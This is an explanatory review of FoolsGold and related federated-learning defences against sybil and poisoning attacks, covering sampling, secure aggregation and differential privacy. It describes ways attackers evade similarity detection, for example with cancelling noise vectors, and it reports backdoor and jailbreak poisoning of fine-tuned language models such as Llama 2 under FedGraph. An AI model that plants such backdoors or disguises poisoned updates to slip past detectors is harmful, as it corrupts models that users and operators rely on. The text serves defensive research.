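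More recently, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also observed in *FedGraph* that, when clients fine-tuned large language models, malicious clients' updates were strongly consistent while honest clients' were more dispersed. They used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, with moderately non-IID data. The clients trained small add-on modules for three models of about 7 billion parameters each, and the attackers used five existing backdoor methods.

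FedGraph, the defence proposed by Chen and colleagues, links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then groups clients that have similar positions in the resulting network, based for example on how many links each has, and excludes any client outside the main group. On average it detected 95.5 per cent of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.33 per cent of honest ones. In tests where the backdoor made Llama 2 produce negative text, the attack succeeded between 44 and 92 per cent of the time under plain averaging, and never under FedGraph. Some other attacks succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time under FedGraph, including one jailbreak attack on the same model at 21 per cent, although Chen and colleagues say that success rates were consistently below 10 per cent.

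FedGraph relies on an honest majority as well as the premise, because the main group must contain more than half of all clients. In the simplest case, four attackers are linked to each other and six honest clients have no links. The six form the main group because they occupy the same position in the network, even though their updates are not alike. With six attackers and four honest clients, the same procedure would keep the attackers. FoolsGold does not depend on a majority in this way.

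Attackers with a common aim are harder to detect by similarity when they divide the work, since they may change different parameters. In a distributed backdoor, each attacker trains the model on a different part of the trigger, and the model learns the whole trigger from their combined updates. Fung and colleagues list this among the attacks that FoolsGold does not handle well. *More is Better (Mostly)* reports that FoolsGold also failed against several attackers at once, and suggests that their updates were already very unlike each other.

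### Sybils that disguise their updates

Clowns can choose their updates specifically to defeat the comparison. Suppose that two sybils want to send the same poisoned update $a$. One adds a noise vector $\zeta$ to it and the other subtracts the same vector. The noise cancels when the server adds the updates, so the model still moves by $2a$. If $\zeta$ is perpendicular to $a$, the similarity between the two updates is

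$$\frac{\|a\|^2 - \|\zeta\|^2}{\|a\|^2 + \|\zeta\|^2}$$

Two attackers can make their updates less similar by adding opposite noise vectors, both perpendicular to the poisoned update, to their copies of it. If the noise is 70 per cent as long as the poisoned update, the cosine similarity falls to 0.34, which is low enough for the defence to give both attackers full weight. If the noise is as long as the poisoned update, the similarity is 0. A larger group can use several noise vectors perpendicular to one another, each paired with its opposite.

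The attack worked on MNIST when Fung and colleagues compared updates across all of the model's parameters. When they compared only the most important parameters, fewer than 10 per cent of the total, the attack rate was near 0. When they compared only 1 per cent of the parameters, honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell. Weighting each parameter by its importance worked about as well as the best cut-off and did not require choosing one.

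MNIST is a favourable test for this filter because its images have large areas that contain no information. The filter does not help against noise on parameters that do matter. Such noise still cancels in the sum if both sybils have the same weight.

In another attack, the sybils record everything they have sent and calculate how similar their histories are. They send poisoned updates when the similarity is below a threshold $M$ and noise otherwise. A lower threshold makes them harder to detect, but they send poison less often. If they send it in a quarter of the rounds, it takes four of them to match one honest client that holds correct data for the class under attack.

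Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two sybils, weighting parameters by importance. FoolsGold detected and removed the attack whenever $M$ was above 0.27. At $M = 0.01$ the sybils escaped detection, but the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each opposing honest client, according to the 2018 paper. Under plain averaging, the attacker would only need more sybils than there are opposing clients.

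The attacker must also guess the right threshold, which depends on the number of honest clients and the data they hold. But needing ten sybils per client is a weak deterrent if accounts are easy to create, as Fung and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that the strategy can defeat FoolsGold, and suggest comparing random parts of the updates or histories so that sybils cannot work out what similarity the server will measure.

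### Updates that pass for honest ones

Many recent attacks target rules that exclude outliers, so the attackers try to stay close to the honest clients. Some of these attacks would make the attackers easier for FoolsGold to detect. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes the usual method, in which one attacker estimates an honest update, shifts it in a harmful direction and shares the result with the other attackers. They all then send identical or nearly identical updates.

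The A Little Is Enough attack keeps every parameter within the normal spread of honest values. In Li and colleagues' tests on IID CIFAR-10, five attackers using it reduced accuracy to 10 per cent under Krum, the median and the trimmed mean when each client sent one gradient per round. The attack had almost no effect on IID MNIST. They attribute this to honest updates varying less on MNIST, so attackers can alter their updates less without standing out.

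The same approach works against rules based on cosine similarity. FLAME, a defence against backdoors, keeps a majority group of updates that point in similar directions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, got past it by rotating the poisoned updates towards the honest ones until they were no further from the honest updates than those were from each other. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) reports results for Faker, another attack on similarity measures, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. On IID MNIST, six defences had error rates between 6 and 14 per cent without an attack and between 12 and 90 per cent under Faker.

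None of these results tests FoolsGold. Yang and colleagues' attackers start from the same poisoned vector and rotate it towards the same reference, so their updates should stay very similar to one another. FoolsGold could therefore catch a group of attackers that FLAME accepts, provided the honest clients' data is varied enough.

Mouri and colleagues' own attack, XFED, avoids the copying. They assume malware has infected many phones, which never communicate with each other and have no information about the server's defence. Each phone trains on its owner's real data and adds a preset harmful vector to the resulting update before sending it. It scales the vector using only the global models it has received. In tests on six datasets, XFED got past eight defences and did more damage than six existing attacks. FoolsGold is not meant to stop untargeted attacks like XFED, but a targeted attack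 could use infected phones in the same way.

How alike would such attackers be? Suppose that each one sends an honest update of length 1 plus a shared harmful vector of length $\gamma$. If the honest parts are perpendicular to each other and to the harmful vector, the similarity between any two attackers is

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

At $\gamma = 1.3$ the similarity between attackers is 0.63 and FoolsGold removes them all, but at $\gamma = 0.75$ it is 0.36 and they keep full weight. FoolsGold therefore limits how far each attacker can push the model in the harmful direction, but not their combined push, which at $\gamma = 0.75$ has length 7.5 for ten attackers and 75 for 100.

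In Fung and colleagues' experiments with diluted data, the honest part of each sybil's data came from the same digits or the same mix of digits, so it made the sybils more similar. Infected phones, by contrast, have real owners with different habits, and the more non-IID their data is, the better it hides what the phones have in common.

A counterargument is that well-hidden attacks do little harm. Fung and colleagues argue that sybils pursue their goal less directly as they become less alike. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, study a defence that examines how each update changes under lossy compression. They similarly argue that changes to an honest update that are too slight for the server to notice are also less likely to affect the model much. Their experiments are consistent with this. With nine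 attackers among 25 clients and IID data, the defence had the best accuracy in seven of 18 settings and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the rest.

The argument is more convincing for one attacker than for a group, because small contributions in the same direction add up. Shome and Eiers can leave large groups aside because they assume an honest majority, an assumption FoolsGold does not make. McGaughey and colleagues dispute the argument even for one attacker. They point out that a small, well-chosen change to a deep network's parameters can greatly alter its behaviour, and their adaptive attacker succeeded while Multi-Krum accepted its updates as normal.

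The premise therefore covers groups of attackers whose updates are more alike than different on the parameters the server compares. Clones meet this condition, and so do act-alikes that teach the model the same trigger or false label, unless they mask the similarity with varied honest data or noise. FoolsGold works best against an attacker who creates many fake accounts and has little real data to put in them. It works much less well against one who has taken over real users' devices, since each device has its own data.

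## At least one honest client

FoolsGold detects sybils by contrasting them with honest clients, so some honest clients must take part. Research on poisoning defences relies on three versions of this condition, some much stronger than others.

| Condition | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| One honest client | FoolsGold's division by the largest value |
| Class coverage: an honest holder for every class | FoolsGold's stated requirement |
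| Honest majority | Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and most theory |

Class coverage and an honest majority are independent. If 990 sybils join ten honest clients who each hold a different digit, the honest clients cover every class but make up only 1 per cent of clients. If 99 of 100 clients are honest but only the attacker has images of the digit 1, the honest majority does not cover that class.

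Even a perfect detector of attackers could not protect a class that no honest client has examples of. If an attacker holds the only 1s and labels them as 7s, the server can accept the attacker's updates, in which case the model learns to classify 1s as 7s, or reject them, in which case the model has no training examples of 1s.

Under plain averaging, a class can be poisoned even when an honest client has examples of it. In the opening MNIST experiment by Fung and colleagues, two sybils outweighed the only honest client with images of the digit 1. With FoolsGold, one honest client with examples of the class can be enough, provided the server does not mistake that client for a sybil.

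A defence with the wrong setting can also fail when most clients are honest. Fung and colleagues had five sybils attack ten honest clients who held uniform samples of MNIST. The server used Multi-Krum, set to expect two attackers. The sybils kept training from meeting its stopping condition, which wasted the honest clients' time and computing power. Multi-Krum prevented the attack when it was set to expect more attackers than there were sybils.

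### A round with only sybils

FoolsGold assumes that at least one client is honest when it divides every client's value by the largest one. Suppose that only two sybils take part, with a similarity of 0.95. Each has a value of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and 0.05/0.05 is 1, so both get full weight. If an honest client with a similarity of 0.1 to each sybil joins them, the largest value rises to about 0.99. The sybils' values stay near 0.05, and the logit step reduces their weights to 0.

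When the two sybils are the only clients, a closer match between them makes no difference. At a similarity of 0.999, their values are 0.001, and the division still restores both to 1. If their histories match exactly, the formula divides 0 by 0. In a larger group of sybils, the most distinctive one always gets full weight.

Without the division, both values would stay at 0.05, the logit would turn them into 0, and the round would leave the model unchanged. But the server cannot just drop the division, because it also protects honest clients who resemble each other. An operator could skip rounds in which the largest value is very low, say below 0.1, but would need to know how alike honest clients can be.

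### Exchanging the roles

Most theory assumes an honest majority because the updates alone may not show which clients are honest. Suppose that three of five clients send the update $a$ and the other two send a very different update $b$. A rule designed to tolerate three attackers must work whether the two clients sending $b$ are the honest ones or the attackers. The server receives the same five vectors in both cases, so a rule that uses only the vectors gives the same result, which cannot be close to both $a$ and $b$. Observing more rounds does not help, because each group can behave the same way throughout training whether it is honest or malicious. If the server knows that at most two clients are malicious, the three sending $a$ must be honest.

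*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) still assumes that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, because the problem is otherwise unsolvable in general. It also requires a limit on how much honest clients' data can differ. Without one, a server cannot tell a malicious update from an honest update based on unusual data.

To tolerate a malicious majority, a defence needs information that the vectors do not contain. FoolsGold adds the assumption that attackers' vectors vary less than those of honest clients. It too gives the same answer when the two groups swap roles, so the answer is right only if that assumption holds. FLTrust adds a small clean dataset, which Cao and colleagues call a root of trust. The dataset acts like one extra client that the server knows to be honest.

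### Keeping several models

With list-decodable learning, the server doesn't have to choose between the two readings during training. It keeps a list of models, at least one of which should be good, and somebody picks from the list later. *LiD-FL* (2024), by Liu, Shan and colleagues, applies this idea to federated learning.

In each round, the server randomly picks one model from its list of $q$ models and one client to train it. It adds the trained model to the list, which now holds $q+1$ models, and sends the whole list to all clients. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest error on its own validation data, while attackers can vote for any model. The server then deletes the model with the fewest votes.

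The length of the list depends on the honest share of clients, $\gamma$. If all honest clients vote for the best model, it gets at least a share $\gamma$ of the votes. The average share is $1/(q+1)$, and a model with more than the average cannot come last. The best model therefore stays on the list if $\gamma > 1/(q+1)$, which holds whenever $q$ is at least $1/\gamma$ rounded down. Two models are enough if 40 per cent of clients are honest, but the server needs 100 if only 1 per cent are.

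The extra information here comes from honest clients' data, which the clients use to judge complete models as well as to train them. The server must also know a lower bound on $\gamma$. At the end, each client can test the models on its own data and use the one that works best.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 35 clients, 60 per cent of them malicious. The best neural network on the list reached at least 71 per cent accuracy under each of six attacks. Plain averaging, two kinds of median and a limit on update length each fell to 1 per cent or less under at least one attack. Against random noise, however, the length limit reached 78 per cent and the best network 71 per cent.

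These results are for IID data, and the convergence proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Voting would probably work less well if each client held a single digit, because honest clients would prefer different models. None of the six attacks planted a backdoor. Voters could easily miss one, because a model with a backdoor can do well on clean data.

### The test with 990 sybils

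Fung and colleagues tested the logit step with 990 sybils and ten honest clients, so their test also shows how FoolsGold performs without an honest majority. Each honest client held data for one digit, and only one of them held 1s. All 990 sybils tried to make the model classify 1s as 7s.

With the logit step, the attack failed almost completely. The test error was nearly 16 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for plain averaging without an attack in the opening experiment, so the defence may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The number of sybils seems to have made little difference, since the error was only two percentage points lower in the test of the history, which used five sybils. Fung and colleagues explain that a larger group gives FoolsGold more evidence of similarity.

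The result supports the claim that FoolsGold needs no honest majority, at least when the honest clients' data is as varied as possible. No two honest clients shared a digit, so their updates were easy to tell apart. It also meant that the model would have lost a class if FoolsGold had excluded any of the ten.

### Drawing a few clients per round

FoolsGold's algorithm takes an update from every client in every round, whereas large services use only a sample. If the server draws ten of these 1,000 clients at random, the chance that none of them is honest is

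$$\binom{990}{10}\Big/\binom{1000}{10} \approx 0.904$$

In about 90 per cent of rounds, then, every participant is a sybil. If the server compares only the clients it has drawn, the division gives at least one of them full weight. The honest client with the 1s takes part in only one round in 100. The attack would probably succeed, even though the whole population meets both the one-client and class-coverage conditions.

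Coverage only has to hold over training as a whole, because a model can learn a digit from a client that takes part occasionally, but the division needs an honest client in every round. If the server drew 100 of the 1,000 clients per round, 35 per cent of rounds would still have no honest client. To be 99 per cent sure of an honest client in every one of 500 rounds, the server would have to draw about 660 clients per round.

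As a less demanding solution, the server could keep the update histories of absent clients and include them when it computes similarities and divides by the largest value. The high value of an absent honest client would then keep the sybils' weights at 0. This would extend the published algorithm, which has no rule for absent clients.

Sampling also affects rules that need an honest majority. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the probability of drawing $i$ malicious clients among $k$ participants, when $f$ of all $N$ clients are malicious:

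$$P(i) = \frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The share of malicious clients in a round varies more when $k$ is small. If each round has probability $P$ of exceeding the rule's limit, the chance that at least one of $W$ rounds does so is $1-(1-P)^W$, which approaches 1 as training continues. Maric and Abbas stress that the model may still be unharmed after such a round, because exceeding the limit removes the guarantee but does not ensure that the attack works.

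Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many clients the server should draw. For an honest majority in all $T$ rounds with probability $p$, when a share $\beta$ of the population is malicious, it is enough to draw

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{-\frac{1}{2}\ln\big(4\beta(1-\beta)\big)} \right\rceil + 2$$

clients per round. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99 per cent, the formula gives these numbers:

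| Malicious share of the population | Clients per round |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |

The formula does not include the total number of clients, so a service with a million clients does not need a larger sample than one with 1,000. The required sample size rises steeply as the malicious share approaches one half. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues found that training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives 57 for that case, which suggests that it includes a margin.

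A single round with a malicious majority can destroy the whole training run, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026). The method it describes, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, limits the damage by clipping the differences between gradients.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes DeMoA, which keeps malicious clients in the minority by storing a running average of each client's gradients on the server. In every round, the server applies a robust rule to the averages of all clients, including clients it has not contacted, and gradually shrinks old averages.

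The experiments used 25 clients, five of them malicious. When each client has a 10 per cent chance of taking part, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 7 per cent of rounds. At 50 per cent, this happens about once in 2,200 rounds. Two standard methods combined with a robust rule collapsed during the first pass through CIFAR-10 at 10 per cent participation, and by the fourth pass through MNIST at 50 per cent. DeMoA was the most accurate method in most settings. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP usually remained stable but was less accurate.

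The proof for DeMoA covers a much smaller share of malicious clients than the experiments do. In a simplified case with typical constants, Otsuka and colleagues require that share to be below $1/(600(1-p))$, where $p$ is now the participation rate. At 10 per cent participation, that is less than 0.2 per cent of clients, compared with 20 per cent in the tests. They call the condition mild because the limit does not shrink to zero as participation falls.

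All these calculations assume that honest and malicious clients are equally likely to take part. An attacker can instead keep its clients available all the time, or send updates only when few others do. If malicious clients take part with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$, Maric and Abbas give the expected malicious share of a round as

$$\frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B + (N-f)\,p_H}$$

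If 10 per cent of clients are malicious and always available, while honest clients are available a tenth of the time, malicious clients make up on average 53 per cent of those available. Maric and Abbas suggest skipping or delaying rounds with too few clients and capping the weight of clients that take part unusually often. For FoolsGold, a minimum number of participants would help little against 990 sybils, since even a round with hundreds of clients may contain no honest one.

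### How many clients an attacker can control

The realistic size of an attack depends on whether the attacker has to take over real devices or can create fake clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most research assumes far too many attackers. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker who had to take over real devices would need about 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients.

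They tested untargeted attacks with much smaller shares. The table shows accuracy under plain averaging, in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients train on poisoned data | 0.01% of clients send poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust, which seems generous when one malicious client in 10,000 can lower accuracy on FEMNIST by ten percentage points. Their case for simple robust rules is stronger, since even with 1 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent in most settings. They also consider poisoned updates unlikely when the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, which sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software.

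Their results do not show how many clients a targeted attack needs, which depends on how many honest clients hold the target class. If the class is rare, few honest clients may hold it, and an attacker with a tiny share of all clients could outnumber them.

Fake clients can be much cheaper than compromised ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares their costs for a service that has about 3,400 clients and limits the length of updates. Its figures imply that a fake client costs $1 and a compromised one costs $100.

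| Attack | Malicious clients | Cost | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% compromised | 170 | $17,000 | 3.0 |
| 5% fake | 179 | $179 | 1.4 |
| 30% fake | 1,458 | $1,458 | 17.0 |

At the same price of $1 per account, an attacker would need about $430 million to control 30 per cent of the clients in a service with a billion honest ones, but only $990 for the 990 sybils in Fung and colleagues' test. A malicious majority is therefore a realistic threat mainly to small services that anyone can join and that don't check new accounts well.

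Random sampling favours the defender in large services. *RoFL* (2021) argues that an attacker is unlikely to control a large part of every round when the server draws clients from a much larger pool. If 0.1 per cent of a large population is malicious and the server draws 50 clients, 95 per cent of rounds contain no attacker. Nearly all the others contain exactly one, and FoolsGold is weakest against a lone attacker. The server would have to compare clients from different rounds to find a group of sybils in such a service.

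## Updates the server can see

FoolsGold compares individual updates, so the server must be able to read them. Clients have a good reason to prevent the server from reading them, because an update can reveal the data it was computed from.

Suppose a client trains a softmax classifier and computes its gradient from a single image, whose pixel values form the vector $x$. For each class $c$, the model has one weight per pixel and one constant term. The gradient is $(p_c - y_c)\,x$ for the weights and $p_c - y_c$ for the constant, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class and $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The server can recover the image exactly by dividing the weights' gradient by the constant's gradient. It also learns the label, since $p_c - y_c$ is negative only for the true class.

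In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, Nayak (2024) cites an attack by Zhu and colleagues that reconstructed training images and labels from shared gradients. A larger batch mixes several images together, which makes recovery harder but not impossible. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) warn that a dishonest or compromised service provider could infer private details about participants from their individual updates.

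FoolsGold relies on the same leak. It can tell clients apart because their updates reflect their data. In the one-digit MNIST tests, an honest client's update shows which digit that client holds. Keeping a history of each client's updates makes the leak worse, because adding up many updates cancels the random differences between batches.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates. Deshmukh (2024), in an overview also titled *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, explains the scheme that Bonawitz and colleagues proposed. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

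Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have the values 4, 7 and 2 to send. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap round to stay between 0 and 99. Clients 1 and 2 share the secret 58, clients 1 and 3 share 21, and clients 2 and 3 share 90.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +58 + 21 | 83 |
| 2 | 7 | −58 + 90 | 39 |
| 3 | 2 | −21 − 90 | 91 |

The numbers the clients send add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100, and 4 + 7 + 2 is also 13. The server learns nothing from any one number on its own, because the random masks make every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. For a real model, clients round their parameter changes to whole numbers, use a much larger modulus and mask each parameter separately.

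If client 3 loses its connection before sending, the masks 21 and 90 no longer cancel. The server then gets 22 instead of 11 for the other two clients and needs more messages from them to remove the leftover masks. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that requiring devices to stay online through several rounds of messages has limited its use.

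This protection assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. A malicious server can defeat it, for example by surrounding one real client with fake ones.

### Why the sum is not enough

Could a server detect sybils from the sum alone? Two small cases show that it cannot.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
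| Case B | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (2, 1) |

In case A, clients 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 1, and client 3 is perpendicular to both. FoolsGold gives the matching pair no weight and applies (0, 1) to the model. In case B, clients 2 and 3 match, so FoolsGold applies (2, 0). A rule given only the sum receives (2, 1) in both cases, so it cannot produce both results. The coordinate-wise median also needs the individual updates, since it is (1, 0) in case A and (0, 0.5) in case B.

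The same holds for any non-zero sum. The clients may all have sent identical updates, or one may have added a large vector to its update while another subtracted the same vector from its own, which leaves the sum unchanged. The sybils that disguise themselves with opposite noise vectors rely on this cancellation.

Observing more rounds does not help if the same clients take part each time, since cases A and B could repeat throughout training. The server can learn more if the participants change. Suppose clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, 1 and 3 in the next, and 2 and 3 in a third. If every client sends the same update each time, the server can add the first two sums and subtract the third to get twice client 1's update. Real updates change between rounds, so the server would get only an estimate. Making that estimate would also undo the privacy that secure aggregation is supposed to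 provide.

### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides the updates but not the sum or the finished model, which can also reveal something about individuals. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client's data and any set $S$ of possible results,

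$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that one client's data hardly changes the probability of any result, and $\delta$ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes two Google systems for finding new words that people type on the Gboard keyboard. Against a server that looked at individual reports, the older system guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 10$ per device per day, which allows a result to become about 22,000 times as likely. The newer system guarantees $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ per device per week, which limits the change to a factor of three.

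Whether FoolsGold can still compare updates depends on who adds the noise. Under central differential privacy, a trusted server reads the updates and adds noise to the combined result. Under local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update even from the server. Under distributed differential privacy, each client adds a little noise, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, which contains enough noise in total to protect them.

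Distributed differential privacy includes secure aggregation, which rules out FoolsGold. Central differential privacy leaves the updates readable, but the server must scale its noise to the largest change that one client can cause in the result. If every update has a length of at most 1, adding a client changes a plain sum by at most 1. Under FoolsGold, a new client can also change everyone else's weight. In the earlier case with nine honest clients at a similarity of 0.7, a distinctive tenth client reduced the other nine weights from 1 to 0. With updates of length 1, that changes the weighted sum by more than 7, so the server would need over seven times as much noise for the same guarantee. Nayak makes the general point that discarding or reweighting updates changes this calculation.

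### How client noise hides similarity

Let $x$ and $y$ be two updates of equal length with cosine similarity $c$. The clients add independent noise vectors $u$ and $v$, in which each of the $d$ coordinates has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The dot product becomes

$$(x+u)\cdot(y+v) = x\cdot y + x\cdot v + u\cdot y + u\cdot v$$

The last three terms average to zero, so the noise does not change the expected dot product. It does make the updates longer:

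$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x+u\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + d\sigma^2$$

When $d$ is large, the squared length stays close to this average. The similarity of the noisy updates is therefore about

$$c\cdot\frac{\|x\|^2}{\|x\|^2+d\sigma^2}$$

The table applies this to a model with 10,000 parameters and two sybils with a similarity of 0.95 and updates of length 1. The weights are for $\kappa = 1$, with at least one client distinctive enough to keep the largest value near 1.

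| $\sigma$ | $d\sigma^2$ | Similarity | Each sybil's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 9 | 0.10 | 1 |

FoolsGold no longer fully excludes the sybils once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.007, and it gives them full weight from about 0.012. At these levels the noise in each coordinate is tiny, but it adds up over 10,000 coordinates. The noise also makes honest clients with similar data look less alike, so FoolsGold is less likely to reduce their weight by mistake.

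Local differential privacy requires far more noise than this. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, by Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) at Apple, gives a standard formula for the noise needed. For updates of length at most 1,

$$\sigma \ge \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, $\sigma$ is 5.3. The two sybils' similarity then falls to about 0.000003, which the server could not distinguish from the random error of about 0.01.

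Comparing fewer parameters would help. If the 1,000 most important parameters accounted for 90 per cent of each update's squared length, and the sybils were as similar on those as on the full update, their similarity at $\sigma = 0.03$ would be 0.48 instead of 0.10.

The server can also recover some of the signal from the update history. If a client's true update stays the same over $T$ rounds while its noise is fresh each time, the noise term in the formula shrinks to $d\sigma^2/T$. After 100 rounds with $\sigma = 0.03$, the sybils' similarity rises back to 0.87, and FoolsGold would exclude them. However, each noisy update reveals more about the client. By one of the measures Talwar and colleagues use, the privacy loss from each update is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, and the losses add up. To keep the total fixed, the client must increase $\sigma^2$ in proportion to $T$, which cancels the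 benefit of the history.

### Sybils that skip the noise

Fung and colleagues consider FoolsGold compatible with noise added by clients, because the server runs the same aggregation rule either way. They also assume that sybils need not add the noise. Sybils that omit it are easier to detect, because their similarity stays at 0.95 while honest clients' similarities fall towards zero.

Sybils that know about FoolsGold have good reason to add noise that makes their updates look less similar, and the defence would then catch only attackers who had not planned for it. The noise weakens the attack only slightly. If ten sybils add independent noise, their poisoned updates add up to as much as ten times the length of one, while the combined noise is only about three times as long as one client's noise. The sybils can also choose noise vectors that cancel exactly.

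Noise also helps a lone attacker get a longer poisoned update past a limit on length. At $\sigma = 0.03$, noise increases the length of an honest update from 1 to about 3.2. An attacker could leave out the noise and send a poisoned update of length 3.2, and any limit that accepts the honest updates would have to accept it too.

Nayak tested client noise together with the trimmed mean, which is not a similarity-based rule. The synthetic data had 12,000 examples in two classes, split unevenly over 20 clients. Five clients reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 score combines the share of the smaller class that the model finds with how often its predictions of that class are right, and a perfect score is 1.

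| | Accuracy (per cent) | F1 score, smaller class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 84.1 | 0.722 |
| Plain average | 67.7 | 0.030 |
| Plain average with noise | 66.3 | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7 | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with noise | 65.1 | 0.119 |

The noise removed most of the trimmed mean's advantage. Nayak explains that noise disturbs the order of the values in each coordinate, which the trimmed mean uses to decide what to drop. Under attack, the trimmed mean with noise still had a better F1 score than plain averaging, but it was less accurate than always predicting the larger class, which made up about 70 per cent of the examples.

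The privacy guarantee in this test was also weaker than it seems. Nayak's approximate formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 9$ for 60 rounds, but it assumes that each client takes part in only one round in 20. In the algorithm, every client takes part in every round, which raises the formula's result to about 186. The test was one small simulation, so it does not establish how much noise a robust rule can tolerate in general, but it suggests that a system with both defences may need to weaken one of them considerably.

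### Compression

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth. The server can still read each one after decompression, but the loss of detail can change the similarities.

One common method, Top-K, keeps only the $K$ largest parameter changes and sets the rest to zero. This can make two nearly identical updates look unrelated. For example, (3, 2.9) and (2.9, 3) have a similarity of more than 0.999. If each client keeps only its largest value, the server receives (3, 0) and (0, 3), which have a similarity of 0.

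Error-bounded compression is less risky because it limits how far each value can move. If an update has length 1 and 10,000 parameters, and compression changes each value by at most 0.001, the total error has a length of at most 0.1 and the compressed update has a similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. Identical updates from clones also stay identical under any deterministic compression method, whereas independent noise would make them differ.

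Shome and Eiers cite an earlier finding that compression errors can harm robust aggregation when clients are malicious. One remedy from that work is to compress the difference between successive gradients instead of the gradients themselves.

### Anonymous submission

A system can also hide who sent an update. The server then does not know which updates came from the same client, so FoolsGold cannot build each client's update history. FoolsGold could still compare updates within a round, but erratic sybils would be harder to catch.

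The design by Talwar and colleagues combines anonymity with hidden updates. Each device splits its contribution into two shares and sends them to separate servers through a relay that hides the sender. To send 4 modulo 100, a device might give 71 to one server and 33 to the other. Each share alone is a random number, but each server can add up its shares, and combining the two totals gives the overall sum. As long as one server is honest, neither learns an individual contribution.

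Each device also needs an anonymous token that lets it contribute only once to each collection. The tokens remove the link that FoolsGold needs, but they make sybils harder to create, because an attacker needs a real device for every contribution. The servers can reject a batch if contributions arrive at, say, twice the expected rate.

Devices can also attach a proof that their hidden update has norm at most 1. If $k$ of $B$ contributions are malicious, they can then shift the average by at most $k/B$. This limit is useful when few contributions are malicious, but gives little protection against 990 sybils among 1,000 clients.

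### What deployed systems do

Google and Apple have published recent descriptions of how they protect data from phones.

| System | Purpose | What a device sends | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, older system | Training | Model gradients | Secure aggregation with distributed noise |
| Gboard, new system | Training | Training data | Encryption and secure hardware |
| Gboard word discovery | Statistics | Newly typed words | Encryption and secure hardware |
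| Android SafetyCore | Statistics | Measurements of how well safety features work | Secure aggregation inside secure hardware |
| Apple app selection | Training | Model updates | Noise and encryption on the device |

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's two systems for training Gboard models. The older one used secure aggregation and its successor, Willow, together with distributed noise, to limit what the server could learn from each phone, so FoolsGold could not have run on that server.

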